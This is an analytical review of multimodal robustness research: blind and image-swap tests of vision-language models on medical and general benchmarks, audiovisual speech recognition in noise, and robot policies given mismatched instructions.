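### What blind accuracy shows about a model

High blind accuracy shows that a test doesn't require the image, but not that a model ignores an image it is given. For example, on a test of clock photographs with correct captions, a model that reads both perfectly has a mirage score of 1, however much weight it gives the photographs.

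Comparing individual answers with and without the image also can't establish whether a model used the image. If the two answers match, the model may have ignored the image, or the image may have confirmed what the text suggested. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this comparison for each question but treats the result only as a proxy, because the output alone doesn't show which happened.

Reactions to *Mirage* differed on what was at fault. Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took the chest X-ray result as a sign that something was "deeply wrong". *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) rejects a social media claim that models bypass their vision completely, and blames benchmarks that let a model answer correctly from text alone. This explanation fits the blind scores better. Asadi and colleagues themselves say they don't claim that models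 never use images.

A third response, published in October 2026, looks for the cause in training. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues prove that the difference in training loss between the best possible model and the best model that ignores images equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. For example, if the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" 87% of the time and the image always settles it, the image adds 0.56 bits. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, as when two paired images need opposite answers, it adds 1 bit. When the question alone nearly determines the answer, the difference is close to zero, so training does little to discourage a model from ignoring the image.

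The proof shows which outcomes training allows, but training may not produce them. In the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues studied, adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points.

They also point out that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never teaches a model how to handle them. To add such cases, they paired each question with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same subject area and a wrong one from another area, and trained the model to decline the last three. They did this with ten base models, training some of them with more than one random seed. The models answered as though they had valid evidence on 45 to 88% of the blank and wrong images before this training, and on 3 to 18% afterwards.

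On MMStar, which wasn't used in the training, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy with the correct images stayed within one point of the original. Ordinary accuracy therefore didn't reflect a large change in how the model treated missing evidence. The training also caused one model to wrongly decline between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions with valid images across four runs.

### Medical questions without their images

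Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from multiple-choice medical questions based on two journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short description of a case with one or more images, such as X-rays, skin photographs or tissue slides. The table covers 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions:

| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, blind | JAMA, with images | JAMA, blind |
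|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89% | 67.56% | 86.59% | 82.91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95% | 65.01% | 84.84% | 74.93% |
| o3 | 80.89% | 67.03% | 84.75% | 82.65% |
| o4-mini | 75.91% | 66.49% | 80.46% | 78.44% |
| GPT-4o | 66.90% | 37.28% | 69.94% | 68.89% |

When the images were removed, GPT-5 lost 13.3 points on NEJM but only 3.7 on JAMA. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks for the study judged most JAMA questions solvable from the text alone. How much a model appears to depend on images can therefore vary with the benchmark.

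The difference between the two scores also shows only the net effect of the images. On NEJM, GPT-5 answered about 99 more questions correctly with the images than without them. The images may have corrected 99 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 150 and spoiled 51.

The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. The text might ask only, "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the images and 37.71% without them. Random guessing would get about 20%, or 35 questions, right. GPT-5 got 66 right without the images, far more than luck would explain. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it often refused to answer. Refusals count as wrong, while confident guesses are sometimes right, so GPT-4o's low score may reflect better behaviour.

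Two further tests show that GPT-5's extra correct answers depended on the set of options. When the researchers shuffled the options, its blind accuracy fell to 32.0%. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, it fell to exactly 20%. GPT-5 may have recognised questions from its training data by their options, since "What is the diagnosis?" fits many cases. Or it may have inferred the answer from the options, for example if the question writers wrote the wrong ones as variations on the right one.

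The replacement test is also good evidence that GPT-5 used the images. When four of the options were irrelevant, it scored 90.9% with the image and 20% without it. Irrelevant options make the question easier, because a rough impression of the image may be enough to rule them out. Even so, the image raised accuracy by about 71 points in a model that had scored well above chance without it with the original options.

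### Swapping the image

Replacing an image with another comes closer to measuring how much weight a model gives it. Removing the image doesn't measure that. In 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that fitted a previously wrong option, making it the correct answer, and left the question and options unchanged.

| Model | Original image | Swapped image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
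| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | 135.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | 128.3% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | 129.2% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | 109.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | 78.3% |

Gu and colleagues conclude from the falls in score that the models rely on learned associations between pictures and answers and don't really interpret the images. But the sums in the last column suggest substantial use of the image. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer to both versions of a question and could be right on only one, so its two scores couldn't add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have answered both versions correctly on at least 35% of the questions. For o4-mini the minimum is only 9%, which is weak evidence with 40 questions, and GPT-4o's scores are inconclusive.

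The swap test is more informative than a blind test. A model can score well without images and still use every image it is given, but it can't score well on both versions of a swapped question unless its answers depend on the image.

The reason the models did worse after the swap is less clear. They may have kept giving the original answer because the question or options suggested it, or because the published case was in their training data. The new images may also have been harder to read. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the replacements could differ in how clearly they showed the condition. If GPT-5 reads the original images correctly 83% of the time and the new ones 52% of the time, the difference in difficulty alone would explain the drop.

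The models' wrong answers could help separate these explanations. If the models were sticking to the original answer, most of their errors after the swap would be that answer, whereas errors caused by hard-to-read images would be spread more evenly over the wrong options. Clinicians could also answer the swapped questions, which would show how much harder the swap had made them.

### Auditing the questions

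A blind test shows what a model can already answer without images, but a benchmark may contain patterns that the model has not learned. Brown and colleagues look for these patterns by training on the test set. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out once, so every question is scored using a model that was not trained on it. They propose that designers run this check before releasing a benchmark.

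They used Qwen2-7B for the check and compared its score with the same model's score before training:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, which leave patterns in the answers. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them. MMMU has few such patterns, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, probably from general knowledge. Answer patterns and questions answerable from general knowledge are separate problems, so a benchmark can pass a test for one and still have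 the other.

A model doesn't need access to the test answers to learn such patterns. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without it. Because the two gains were so similar, the first isn't good evidence that the model became much better at judging space from video.

Neither check separates questions that need both inputs from questions that either input can answer. One of the measures that Lin and colleagues use on misinformation datasets, where a model judges a picture together with its text, has the same limitation. It divides the credit for a correct answer between the modalities, and a question counts as balanced if they get equal shares. The shares are equal both when each modality is sufficient alone and when neither is. Lin and colleagues combine this measure with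 two others in their analysis.

In composed image retrieval, a user supplies a picture and a requested change, such as "Show three bottles of soft drink", and the model searches a collection for a picture that fits both. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with both inputs, with only the text and with only the picture. A query counted as solved if a correct picture was among the top ten results.

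| Benchmark | At least one model solved it from one input | Solved only with both inputs | No model solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRR | 83.6% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| FashionIQ | 32.2% | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| LaSCo | 38.7% | 6.9% | 54.5% |
| CIRCO | 74.5% | 24.1% | 1.4% |

On CIRR, which uses photographs of everyday scenes, only 6.5% of queries needed both inputs. A query counted as needing both only if no model solved it from one input. The strongest model solved 64.4% of the queries from one input, compared with 83.6% for all the models combined. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because the collection has 21,552 pictures and ten pictures chosen at random would rarely include the right one.

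The 6.5% describes the benchmark, and the models used both inputs more often than that. Qwen3-VL-8B found the right image for 46.6% of CIRR queries from the text alone, 18.2% from the reference image alone, and 70.1% from both. Adding the reference image to the text clearly helped it, even though for most queries at least one model could find the right image from only one input.

### Filtering out questions that models can answer blind

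Researchers can remove the questions that a model answers correctly without the image. *Mirage* describes a method called B-Clean, which tests every model in a comparison without images and deletes each question that at least one model gets right. Asadi and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and it removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro.

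Many of the questions B-Clean removes may be good ones. If three models guess independently, at least one of them is right 49% of the time with five options and 58% of the time with four. B-Clean could therefore remove about half of a benchmark even if its text contained no clues to the answers.

B-Clean also removes questions that a model needed the image to answer. By the paper's figures, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without. Only about 37 of the 641 were among the 240 questions that B-Clean kept. It therefore deleted at least 148 questions that GPT-5.1 answered correctly only with the image, because another model had answered them correctly without it.

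The scores on the remaining questions are hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and the two Gemini models scored 22.1% and 23.2%, all close to the 20% expected by chance. Keeping only the questions that every model got wrong without the image also raises the share with misleading wording, incorrect answer keys or images too hard for all the models, so the fall doesn't measure how much of the original score came from text.

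Filtering also changed the order of the models on two of the benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points before filtering and trailed it by 1.1 points, or about five questions, afterwards. The loss of the lead is notable, but the new order could be due to chance. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

Brown and colleagues wrote rules that removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, mainly those with predictable answers, and compared this with removing the same number at random. After the filtering, the LLaVA-Video model trained on the benchmark's templates scored 32.0 without video, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with video, down from 57.1. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas random removal left it at 12.4 on average. The choice of questions therefore mattered, although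 the filtering also changed the mix, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones.

After filtering out queries that any model had solved from a single input, Attimonelli and colleagues had people check the remaining 4,741. Only 1,689 of these, or 35.6%, were well formed. The most common fault was a request so broad that many pictures fitted it. On CIRR, 271 queries had seemed to need both inputs, and 147 of them, or 3.5% of the original benchmark, passed the check. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 70.1% of the full benchmark, 17.2% of the queries left after filtering and 24.1% of those that also passed the human check.

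## Speech recognition from sound and lip movements in noise

Blind tests remove an input completely, but noise can degrade it gradually. Audiovisual speech recognition systems, which transcribe speech from a soundtrack and a video of the speaker's mouth, are well suited to studying this because researchers can add a measured amount of noise to the sound without changing the video. A good system should rely more on the video as the noise increases.

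A benchmark of clean recordings hardly tests whether a model combines sound and lip movements well. In *MMS-LLaMA* (2025), adding video lowered the error rate from 13.54% to 7.44% in heavy noise, but only from 1.10% to 0.91% when the sound was clean.

### Word errors, noise levels and effective gain

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In an example from *AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026), a system transcribed "place blue in b 7 please" as "place blew and be 7 please". Three of the six words are wrong, so the error rate is 50%. The rate can exceed 100% when a system adds many words.

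The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB). At 10 dB the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise, at 0 dB they are equal, and at −10 dB the noise is ten times as powerful. The ratio doesn't directly measure how reliable the audio is, because some noises mask speech more than others. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) reports error rates at −10 dB of 26.3 to 40.9% with babble, the sound of many people talking, but only 2.6 to 7.8% with music or environmental sound.

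The effective SNR gain measures how much more noise a system can tolerate at the same error rate when it has video of the speaker's lips as well as sound. Suppose a system has a 20% error rate at 0 dB with sound alone and at −4 dB with video added. Its gain is 4 dB, which means it can tolerate about 2.5 times as much noise power. In 2001, Potamianos and colleagues took the sound-only error rate at 10 dB as the reference and found a gain of about 6 dB for both people and machines.

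### The system with the lowest error

Lin and Harte (2024), in *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, moved the reference to 0 dB because modern systems make few errors at 10 dB. They tested three systems from 2023 on LRS2, a set of clips from BBC television, and LRS3, a set of clips from TED talks. They added pink noise, a steady rushing sound. They also digitally painted over the speaker's lips for the first or middle third of each word. The last three columns give error rates on LRS2 at 0 dB:

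| System | Gain, LRS2 | Gain, LRS3 | Lips visible | Start of word hidden | Middle of word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-AVSR | 3.7 dB | 2.5 dB | 3.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| AV-RelScore | 4.0 dB | 2.3 dB | 13.0% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| AVEC | 6.1 dB | 4.4 dB | 15.6% | 24.6% | 27.0% |

Auto-AVSR had the lowest error at every noise level on both datasets, and AVEC had the highest error in noise but the largest gain. The order by gain is the exact reverse of the order by accuracy on LRS2, but not on LRS3, where AV-RelScore had the smallest gain. This is surprising because AV-RelScore has a component designed to weight sound and video by their reliability.

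Lin and Harte conclude that a system with low error doesn't necessarily gain much from video, and their results on both datasets support this. They also suggest that the most accurate systems may not fully use the video, but this is harder to establish.

### Why a small gain can be consistent with good weighting

The gain compares each system with its own sound-only version, so a system that recognises speech very well from sound alone has a harder standard to meet. For example, suppose an ideal observer uses sound whose reliability is proportional to the ratio of speech power to noise power, and lip movements whose reliability is 1 at every noise level. If the two cues are independent, the observer's combined reliability is the sum of their reliabilities.

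Suppose two observers weight sound and lip movements perfectly, and the lips have a reliability of 1 for both. If the first observer's sound has a reliability of 2 at 0 dB, adding the lips keeps the total at 2 when noise has reduced the sound's reliability to 1. That takes twice as much noise, so the gain is 3 dB. If the second observer has a better sound recogniser, with a reliability of 4 at 0 dB, adding the lips keeps the total at 4 only until the sound's reliability has fallen to 3, and the gain is about 1.2 dB.

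Something similar may have happened with Auto-AVSR, which had 3,448 hours of training data, compared with 818 for AVEC. But the extra data may also have improved its lip reading, which would raise the gain. Separating the two effects would require training both systems on the same recordings.

Auto-AVSR did use the video, since its error rose by 74% in relative terms when the lips were hidden at the start of each word and by 69% when they were hidden in the middle. The increases were 58% and 73% for AVEC, and 65% in both cases for AV-RelScore. In absolute terms, Auto-AVSR's error rose by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 to 11.4 for the others, so the comparison depends on the scale used. Painting over the lips may also disrupt a system in ways that missing information alone would not.

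Lin and Harte also found that, in heavy noise, AVEC made fewer errors on words that are easier to lip-read than on harder ones, while Auto-AVSR showed no significant difference. This is further evidence that AVEC made better use of the lips, though the correlation was only about −0.15, which accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in its errors between words.

### Dividing the credit between sound and video

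Cappellazzo and colleagues estimated how much each input contributed to a system's output, whether or not the output was correct. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members.

With two inputs, the Shapley value of each is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Suppose a system gives a word a log-probability of −8 with neither input, −3 with the sound alone, −6 with the lips alone and −2 with both. If the sound comes first, it adds 5 and the lips then add 1. If the lips come first, they add 2 and the sound then adds 4. The Shapley values are therefore 4.5 for the sound and 1.5 for the lips, so the sound accounts for 75% of the total rise of 6.

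The real calculation treats each short stretch of sound or video as a separate contributor. There are too many possible orders to try them all, so the researchers sampled 2,000 combinations. They then added up each modality's contributions across the whole transcript, ignoring their signs, and divided each sum by the total.

They applied this to six systems on LRS3. In five of them, the sound's share fell as the noise rose, from 63–73% with clean sound to 38–46% at −10 dB. The sixth, Auto-AVSR, stayed at about 57% throughout. These ranges don't hold on LRS2, where the sound's share for Whisper-Flamingo fell only from 94.7% to 88.3%.

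### What a share of influence leaves out

Cappellazzo and colleagues describe the remaining share as a persistent bias towards sound, because they expected the video to dominate in such heavy noise. But they didn't calculate what share an ideal observer would give to the sound, so we can't tell from the study whether the right share at −10 dB is, say, 10% or 40%. It is probably above zero, because even very noisy sound may help to separate words that look the same on the lips, such as "bat" and "pat".

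A share also depends on both the weight a system gives to evidence and the strength of that evidence, which Barua and colleagues separated in their experiments with text and images. Sound could have a 40% share because the system gives appropriate weight to evidence that is still useful, or too much weight to evidence that is nearly useless. Within each noise level, the share was about the same for well and badly transcribed recordings. For Omni-AVSR at −10 dB, it was 45 to 46% whatever the error rate, so the share is little help in judging whether the combination worked.

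Because the method ignores signs, it can also assign a large share to sound that has no net effect. Suppose one stretch of sound raises a word's log-probability by 3, another lowers it by 3, and the lip movements raise it by 4. The sound's effects cancel, but its share is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Noise could plausibly produce many such opposing effects, and the method would count them as reliance on sound.

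The method also depends on how researchers remove an input. Cappellazzo and colleagues replaced the removed features with zeros, but zeros aren't the same as an absence of information to a system that has always received both inputs. Four of the six systems had trained only on sound and video together, and their transcripts became very inaccurate when the sound was missing. If removing the sound ruins a system's transcript no matter what the sound contained, the method assigns sound a large share even when noise has made it useless. This could explain part of Auto-AVSR's constant 57%, which the researchers attribute to fixed weights in the layer that joins the two inputs.

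They acknowledge that zeros are an imperfect substitute, but argue that comparisons are still fair because they treated every system the same way. That is a reasonable defence of the trend within one system as noise rises. It is a weaker defence of comparisons between systems with different training, and it doesn't help interpret the 38 to 46% as an amount.

### Training on lip reading

The error from lips alone is a more useful reference, because noise in the sound doesn't affect it. As the sound becomes useless, the error of a system that weights its inputs well should rise towards the lips-only error but not above it.

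*Pay Attention to CTC* (Haliassos, Mira and Petridis, 2026) reports results for four systems on LRS3 with babble noise. All four were trained on the same recordings without added noise. USR and USR 2.0 are each a single model that learns to transcribe from sound, from lips and from both, while AV-HuBERT and BRAVEn have a separate version for each task. The gains in the table are interpolated between the tested noise levels, with sound-only error at 5 dB as the reference.

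| System | Sound alone, −5 dB | Lips alone | Both, −5 dB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-HuBERT | 94.6% | 51.8% | 56.9% | 3.0 dB |
| BRAVEn | 99.2% | 43.4% | 54.6% | 0.8 dB |
| USR | 104.4% | 36.0% | 36.5% | 4.7 dB |
| USR 2.0 | 94.4% | 36.2% | 33.1% | 4.6 dB |

The two systems with the lowest errors also had the largest gains, so the opposite pattern on LRS2 is not a general rule. USR 2.0 did better with both inputs than with the lips alone, even though its error with the noisy sound alone was 94.4%. AV-HuBERT and BRAVEn did worse with both inputs than their lips-only versions. They may have given the noisy sound too much weight. Or, as the theory of modality competition predicts, the versions trained on both inputs may never have learned to read lips as well as the lips-only versions.

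The same problem appears in *Improving Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Synthetic Visual Data Augmentation* (2026), where a system did slightly better with lip movements alone than with both sound and lip movements once babble noise passed −3 dB.

The gain depends on the choice of reference. BRAVEn's gain is 0.8 dB with the reference at 5 dB but about 4.0 dB with the reference at 0 dB, so gains from studies with different references are not comparable.

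USR's advantage may not come from lip-reading practice alone, because USR and USR 2.0 also learn from their own transcripts of unlabelled recordings. Cappellazzo, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Omni-AVSR*. They trained systems with the same components either on a single task or on all three (sound alone, lips alone, and both together). Training on all three lowered the error with both inputs from 19.1% to 17.8% at −5 dB, and left it at 2.6% at 5 dB. So practice at lip reading helped a little, and only where the sound was poor. The paper doesn't report sound-only errors in noise, so the effect on the gain is unknown.

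### Changing the weights of a finished system

Kim, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, changed the influence of the lips without any retraining. For each piece of the transcript, they ran the system once with both inputs and once with the sound alone. The difference between the two log-probabilities is what the lips added, and they counted some of it again:

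adjusted score = log p(both) + λ × [log p(both) − log p(sound alone)].

With λ at 0.1, the evidence from the lips counts 10% more than before. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 on Llama-AVSR, which passes sound and lip features to a Llama language model. They also tried an adaptive version that estimates from the system's internal signals how much to intervene at each point. These are the error rates on LRS3:

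| Extra influence for the lips | Clean | 0 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB | −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 3.67% | 9.45% | 23.58% | 37.23% |
| 10% | 0.81% | 3.32% | 8.89% | 21.87% | 33.85% |
| 40% | 1.14% | 4.10% | 10.11% | 20.30% | 31.50% |
| Adaptive | 0.82% | 3.30% | 8.66% | 21.67% | 33.69% |

The best fixed value was 10% down to −5 dB and 40% in heavier noise. If Llama-AVSR had already adjusted its weights fully, no extra influence should have helped at any noise level. The improvement is the most direct evidence here that a system shifts too little towards the lips, although the adjustment may also suppress errors unrelated to the weights. The adaptive version did well in moderate noise, but in the heaviest noise it adjusted too little and did worse than a fixed 40%.

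The adaptive version raised the gain as well as lowering the error. With the reference at 0 dB, Llama-AVSR's gain rose from about 2.6 to 3.1 dB, and the gains of the study's two other systems each rose by about 0.4 dB. The sound-only errors didn't change, so a weaker reference can't explain the increase.

Before the adjustment, Llama-AVSR had the lowest error of the three systems on clean sound (0.95%, against 1.42% and 1.63%) but the highest at −15 dB (37.2%, against 33.1% for both others). A benchmark with only clean sound would therefore have ranked first the system that did worst in the heaviest noise. *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers* (Lin, Petridis and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 24.0% for a version of Llama-AVSR trained on lips alone, well below Llama-AVSR's 37.2% at −15 dB.

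### Building reliability into the system

Other researchers train a system to judge the sound and adjust the weights itself. Judging the sound seems feasible. In *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025), a component that labels corrupted segments found 87.8% of them at −10 dB, and 95.3% of the segments it labelled were corrupted.

*Improving Noise Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition via Router-Gated Cross-Modal Feature Fusion* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates how reliable the sound is by predicting the video from it. A poor prediction suggests that noise has corrupted the sound, so the system uses more information from the lips. In an AV-HuBERT system trained on clean sound, this lowered the average error from 13.43% to 7.70%. When the training data included noise, the error fell less, from 8.60% to 7.18%.

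Some of that improvement probably came from the extra layers rather than the reliability estimate. In a smaller experiment, the average error was 7.77% for the original system, 6.67% for the full method, and 7.24% when ordinary layers replaced the reliability-based ones, so the extra layers alone produced about half of the benefit.

In *Robust LLM-based Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with Sparse Modality Alignment*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) reached an error of 12.9% at −10 dB, compared with 25.8 to 42.6% for earlier systems. Their system uses more of the video when its attention is spread widely across the sound, which they take as a sign of uncertainty. It then produces several candidate transcripts, and a language model scores them against an encoded record of the lip movements. At 0 dB, adjusting the use of video lowered the error from 6.7% to 5.5%, and the scoring step lowered it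 to 1.7%, so most of the improvement came from checking the transcripts against the lip movements. Neither this paper nor the one by Lim and colleagues reports sound-only errors in noise, so neither shows whether the gain from adding video improved.

### When the video is the weaker input

In all these experiments the sound gets worse and the video stays good. Jain and Harte tested the reverse, with fairly clean sound and video unlike the training data. These are Auto-AVSR's error rates:

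| Recordings | Sound alone | Lips alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks (LRS3) | 1.00% | 19.10% | 0.90% |
| Six-word commands (GRID) | 12.57% | 66.53% | 21.47% |
| Similar commands, spoken by people hearing loud noise (LombardGrid) | 14.02% | 78.69% | 11.73% |
| Sentences read by professional lipspeakers, seen from the front (TCD-TIMIT) | 4.14% | 25.91% | 7.06% |
| Video calls (RoomReader) | 25.40% | 110.07% | 26.39% |

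Adding the video didn't raise the error on the familiar TED talks. On the six-word commands it raised the error by almost nine points, although the system could have matched its sound-only result by ignoring the lips. Llama-AVSR's error on the same commands rose much more, from 42.26% to 84.14%. So these systems don't always give the lips too little weight, even though they are biased towards sound in heavy noise.

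One of Jain and Harte's results doesn't fit their conclusion that current systems rely on the video regardless of its quality. When the camera in LombardGrid showed speakers from the side instead of the front, Auto-AVSR's lips-only error rose from 64.88% to 92.50%, but its error with both inputs rose only from 11.59% to 11.87%, so the much poorer view of the lips did little harm when the system also had sound.

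Auto-AVSR and Llama-AVSR also use separately trained versions for sound alone and for both inputs, so part of the difference between the two versions' results may come from training. Lin, Petridis and colleagues included two systems that use one model for every input. They collected new clips that matched LRS3 in properties such as length, noise level and head position. Adding the video raised USR's error slightly, from 21.0% to 21.5%, and left AV-HuBERT's almost unchanged. Two of the three systems with separate versions did clearly worse with the video. Auto-AVSR, which had gained the least from video in noise on LRS2, was the only one of the five systems that clearly improved. Its error fell from 16.4% to 14.0%, possibly because its training data included clips from the same collection of videos as the new clips.

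## Robots and sensor systems with corrupted or missing inputs

A robot that weights its inputs wrongly may pick up the wrong object. Researchers have studied this mostly in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. A robot policy's score is the percentage of trials in which it completes the instructed task. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six policies scored between 96.5% and 98.1%, so the standard test barely separates them.

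### Swapped instructions

Xie and Alanwar gave two robot policies instructions that didn't match the usual task for the scene. They used three of LIBERO's groups of tasks, which differ in how much the instruction adds:

- **LIBERO-Goal:** ten tasks start from the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task.
- **LIBERO-Object:** each target object comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout also identifies the task.
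- **LIBERO-Spatial:** ten tasks share one goal and differ only in where the objects start, so the instruction adds nothing.

The researchers kept the scene, replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible there, and recorded which task the policy completed. This swap is not possible in LIBERO-Spatial.

OpenVLA-OFT, an open policy from 2025, is the earlier example of a policy that ignores a cue. It completed the instructed task on 97% of these trials in LIBERO-Goal but on only 0 to 1% in LIBERO-Object, where it completed the scene's usual task on 97 to 100%. A single version trained on all of LIBERO's task groups gave nearly the same result, so separate training doesn't explain the difference.

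π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, also followed 97% of the swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Object it completed the instructed task on 28% of trials, the scene's usual task on 30% and neither on 42%. The instruction still influenced this policy, but often not enough to determine what it did.

The 42% may mean that π0.5 chose one object and then failed to complete the movement, rather than that it blended two movements and reached neither object. In another experiment, reported in *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 unfamiliar instructions in familiar scenes. Its grasps clustered around the instructed object and around the usual one, which makes blending less likely.

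Unlike a caption, a robot's instruction determines which task is correct, so the robot should follow it even when a familiar layout suggests a different task. OpenVLA-OFT's results in LIBERO-Goal show that it can follow instructions, so a general inability to do so doesn't explain its failure in LIBERO-Object.

### What the usual success rate hides

In the standard version of LIBERO-Object, the instruction and the layout always agree. A policy that follows the instruction therefore gets the same score as one that follows the layout.

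Fang and colleagues ran three policies on the standard tasks without an instruction, which showed differences between them. LIBERO-Long contains longer tasks with several steps.

| Policy | Average with instructions | Spatial, none | Object, none | Goal, none | Long, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
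| π0.5 | 96.9% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 get almost equal scores with instructions but very different scores without them. In LIBERO-Object, the policy that scores higher without instructions is the one that ignores them. Damage to an input doesn't affect a policy that never uses it, so a policy can get a high robustness score because it ignores an input, which is a fault the score should reveal.

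*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also found that results depend on the task group. It replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and a modified π0 still scored 96.2% on LIBERO-Object but only 5.4% on LIBERO-Goal.

Fang and colleagues then wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO's scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task on 0.4% of trials and the scene's original task on 78.6%. The figures for π0.5 were 13.2% and 60.9%. The low success rates on the new tasks could mean that a policy defaults to the familiar task or that it lacks the skill for the new one.

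To separate these causes, the researchers removed the object that the original task required and left the new instruction unchanged. Average success across the three policies doubled, from 20% to 40%. π0.5 improved from 24.4% to 54.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT from 1.1% to 14.4%. The familiar object had therefore caused many of the failures, though removing it also made the scene less cluttered. The remaining failures are probably due more to missing skills.

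Fang and colleagues also increased the influence of the instruction without retraining the policy, much as Kim and colleagues did for lip movements in speech recognition. They compared the movement that a policy chose with the instruction to the one chosen from vision alone, and exaggerated the difference:

adjusted movement = vision-only movement + ω × (movement with instruction − vision-only movement).

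Setting ω to 1 changes nothing. With ω at 1.5 and a separately trained vision-only policy, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, which suggests that the instruction had too little weight. OpenVLA-OFT reached only 2.1% even with ω at 3, perhaps because the instruction had hardly changed its movements before.

### A coloured tag that the policy never learned

The training data may explain the results in the three LIBERO groups. If the scene already identifies the task in every training example, the policy doesn't need the instruction and may never learn to use it. But three groups show only a correlation, so Xie and Alanwar tested this explanation by changing the training data.

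They trained two new policies on LIBERO-Goal, where the instruction is normally essential. For one policy, they painted a small square in the corner of every image from the external camera, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square therefore gave the same information as the instruction. If redundancy alone made a policy ignore the instruction, this policy should have learned to ignore it.

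The policy trained with coloured squares essentially never learned what the colours meant. When the square still showed the scene's original task but the instruction gave a different one, the policy completed the instructed task on 92% of trials, against 93% for the policy trained without squares. When the researchers made the instruction unreadable, the policy trained with squares completed the task shown by the square on only 7 to 8% of trials, against 3 to 6% for the other policy. Removing the square or changing its colour made a difference of at most 5 percentage points.

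Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the base model's existing ability to process instructions, which led the policy to rely on the instruction rather than the square when the two modalities competed. In this account, the training data determine whether a policy needs a cue, and earlier training determines which of two sufficient cues it uses. A policy can therefore still use a redundant instruction if it already processes instructions better than the alternative cue.

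That result weakens the simple version of the training-data explanation but doesn't refute it. The square covered less than 2% of the image, and the researchers updated only a limited set of parameters for about 15,000 steps. Longer training or a more prominent cue might have produced a different result. The researchers also didn't directly test whether a head start explains why the layout has the stronger influence in LIBERO-Object.

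A small experiment by Fang and colleagues shows that training data still matter. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one main task in each scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of the alternatives. Across four alternative tasks, it succeeded on 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one and 22 with two. The extra demonstrations may have taught it the movements as well as how much to rely on the instruction, so we can't attribute the improvement to better weighting alone.

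### Changes to the layout, the camera and the robot

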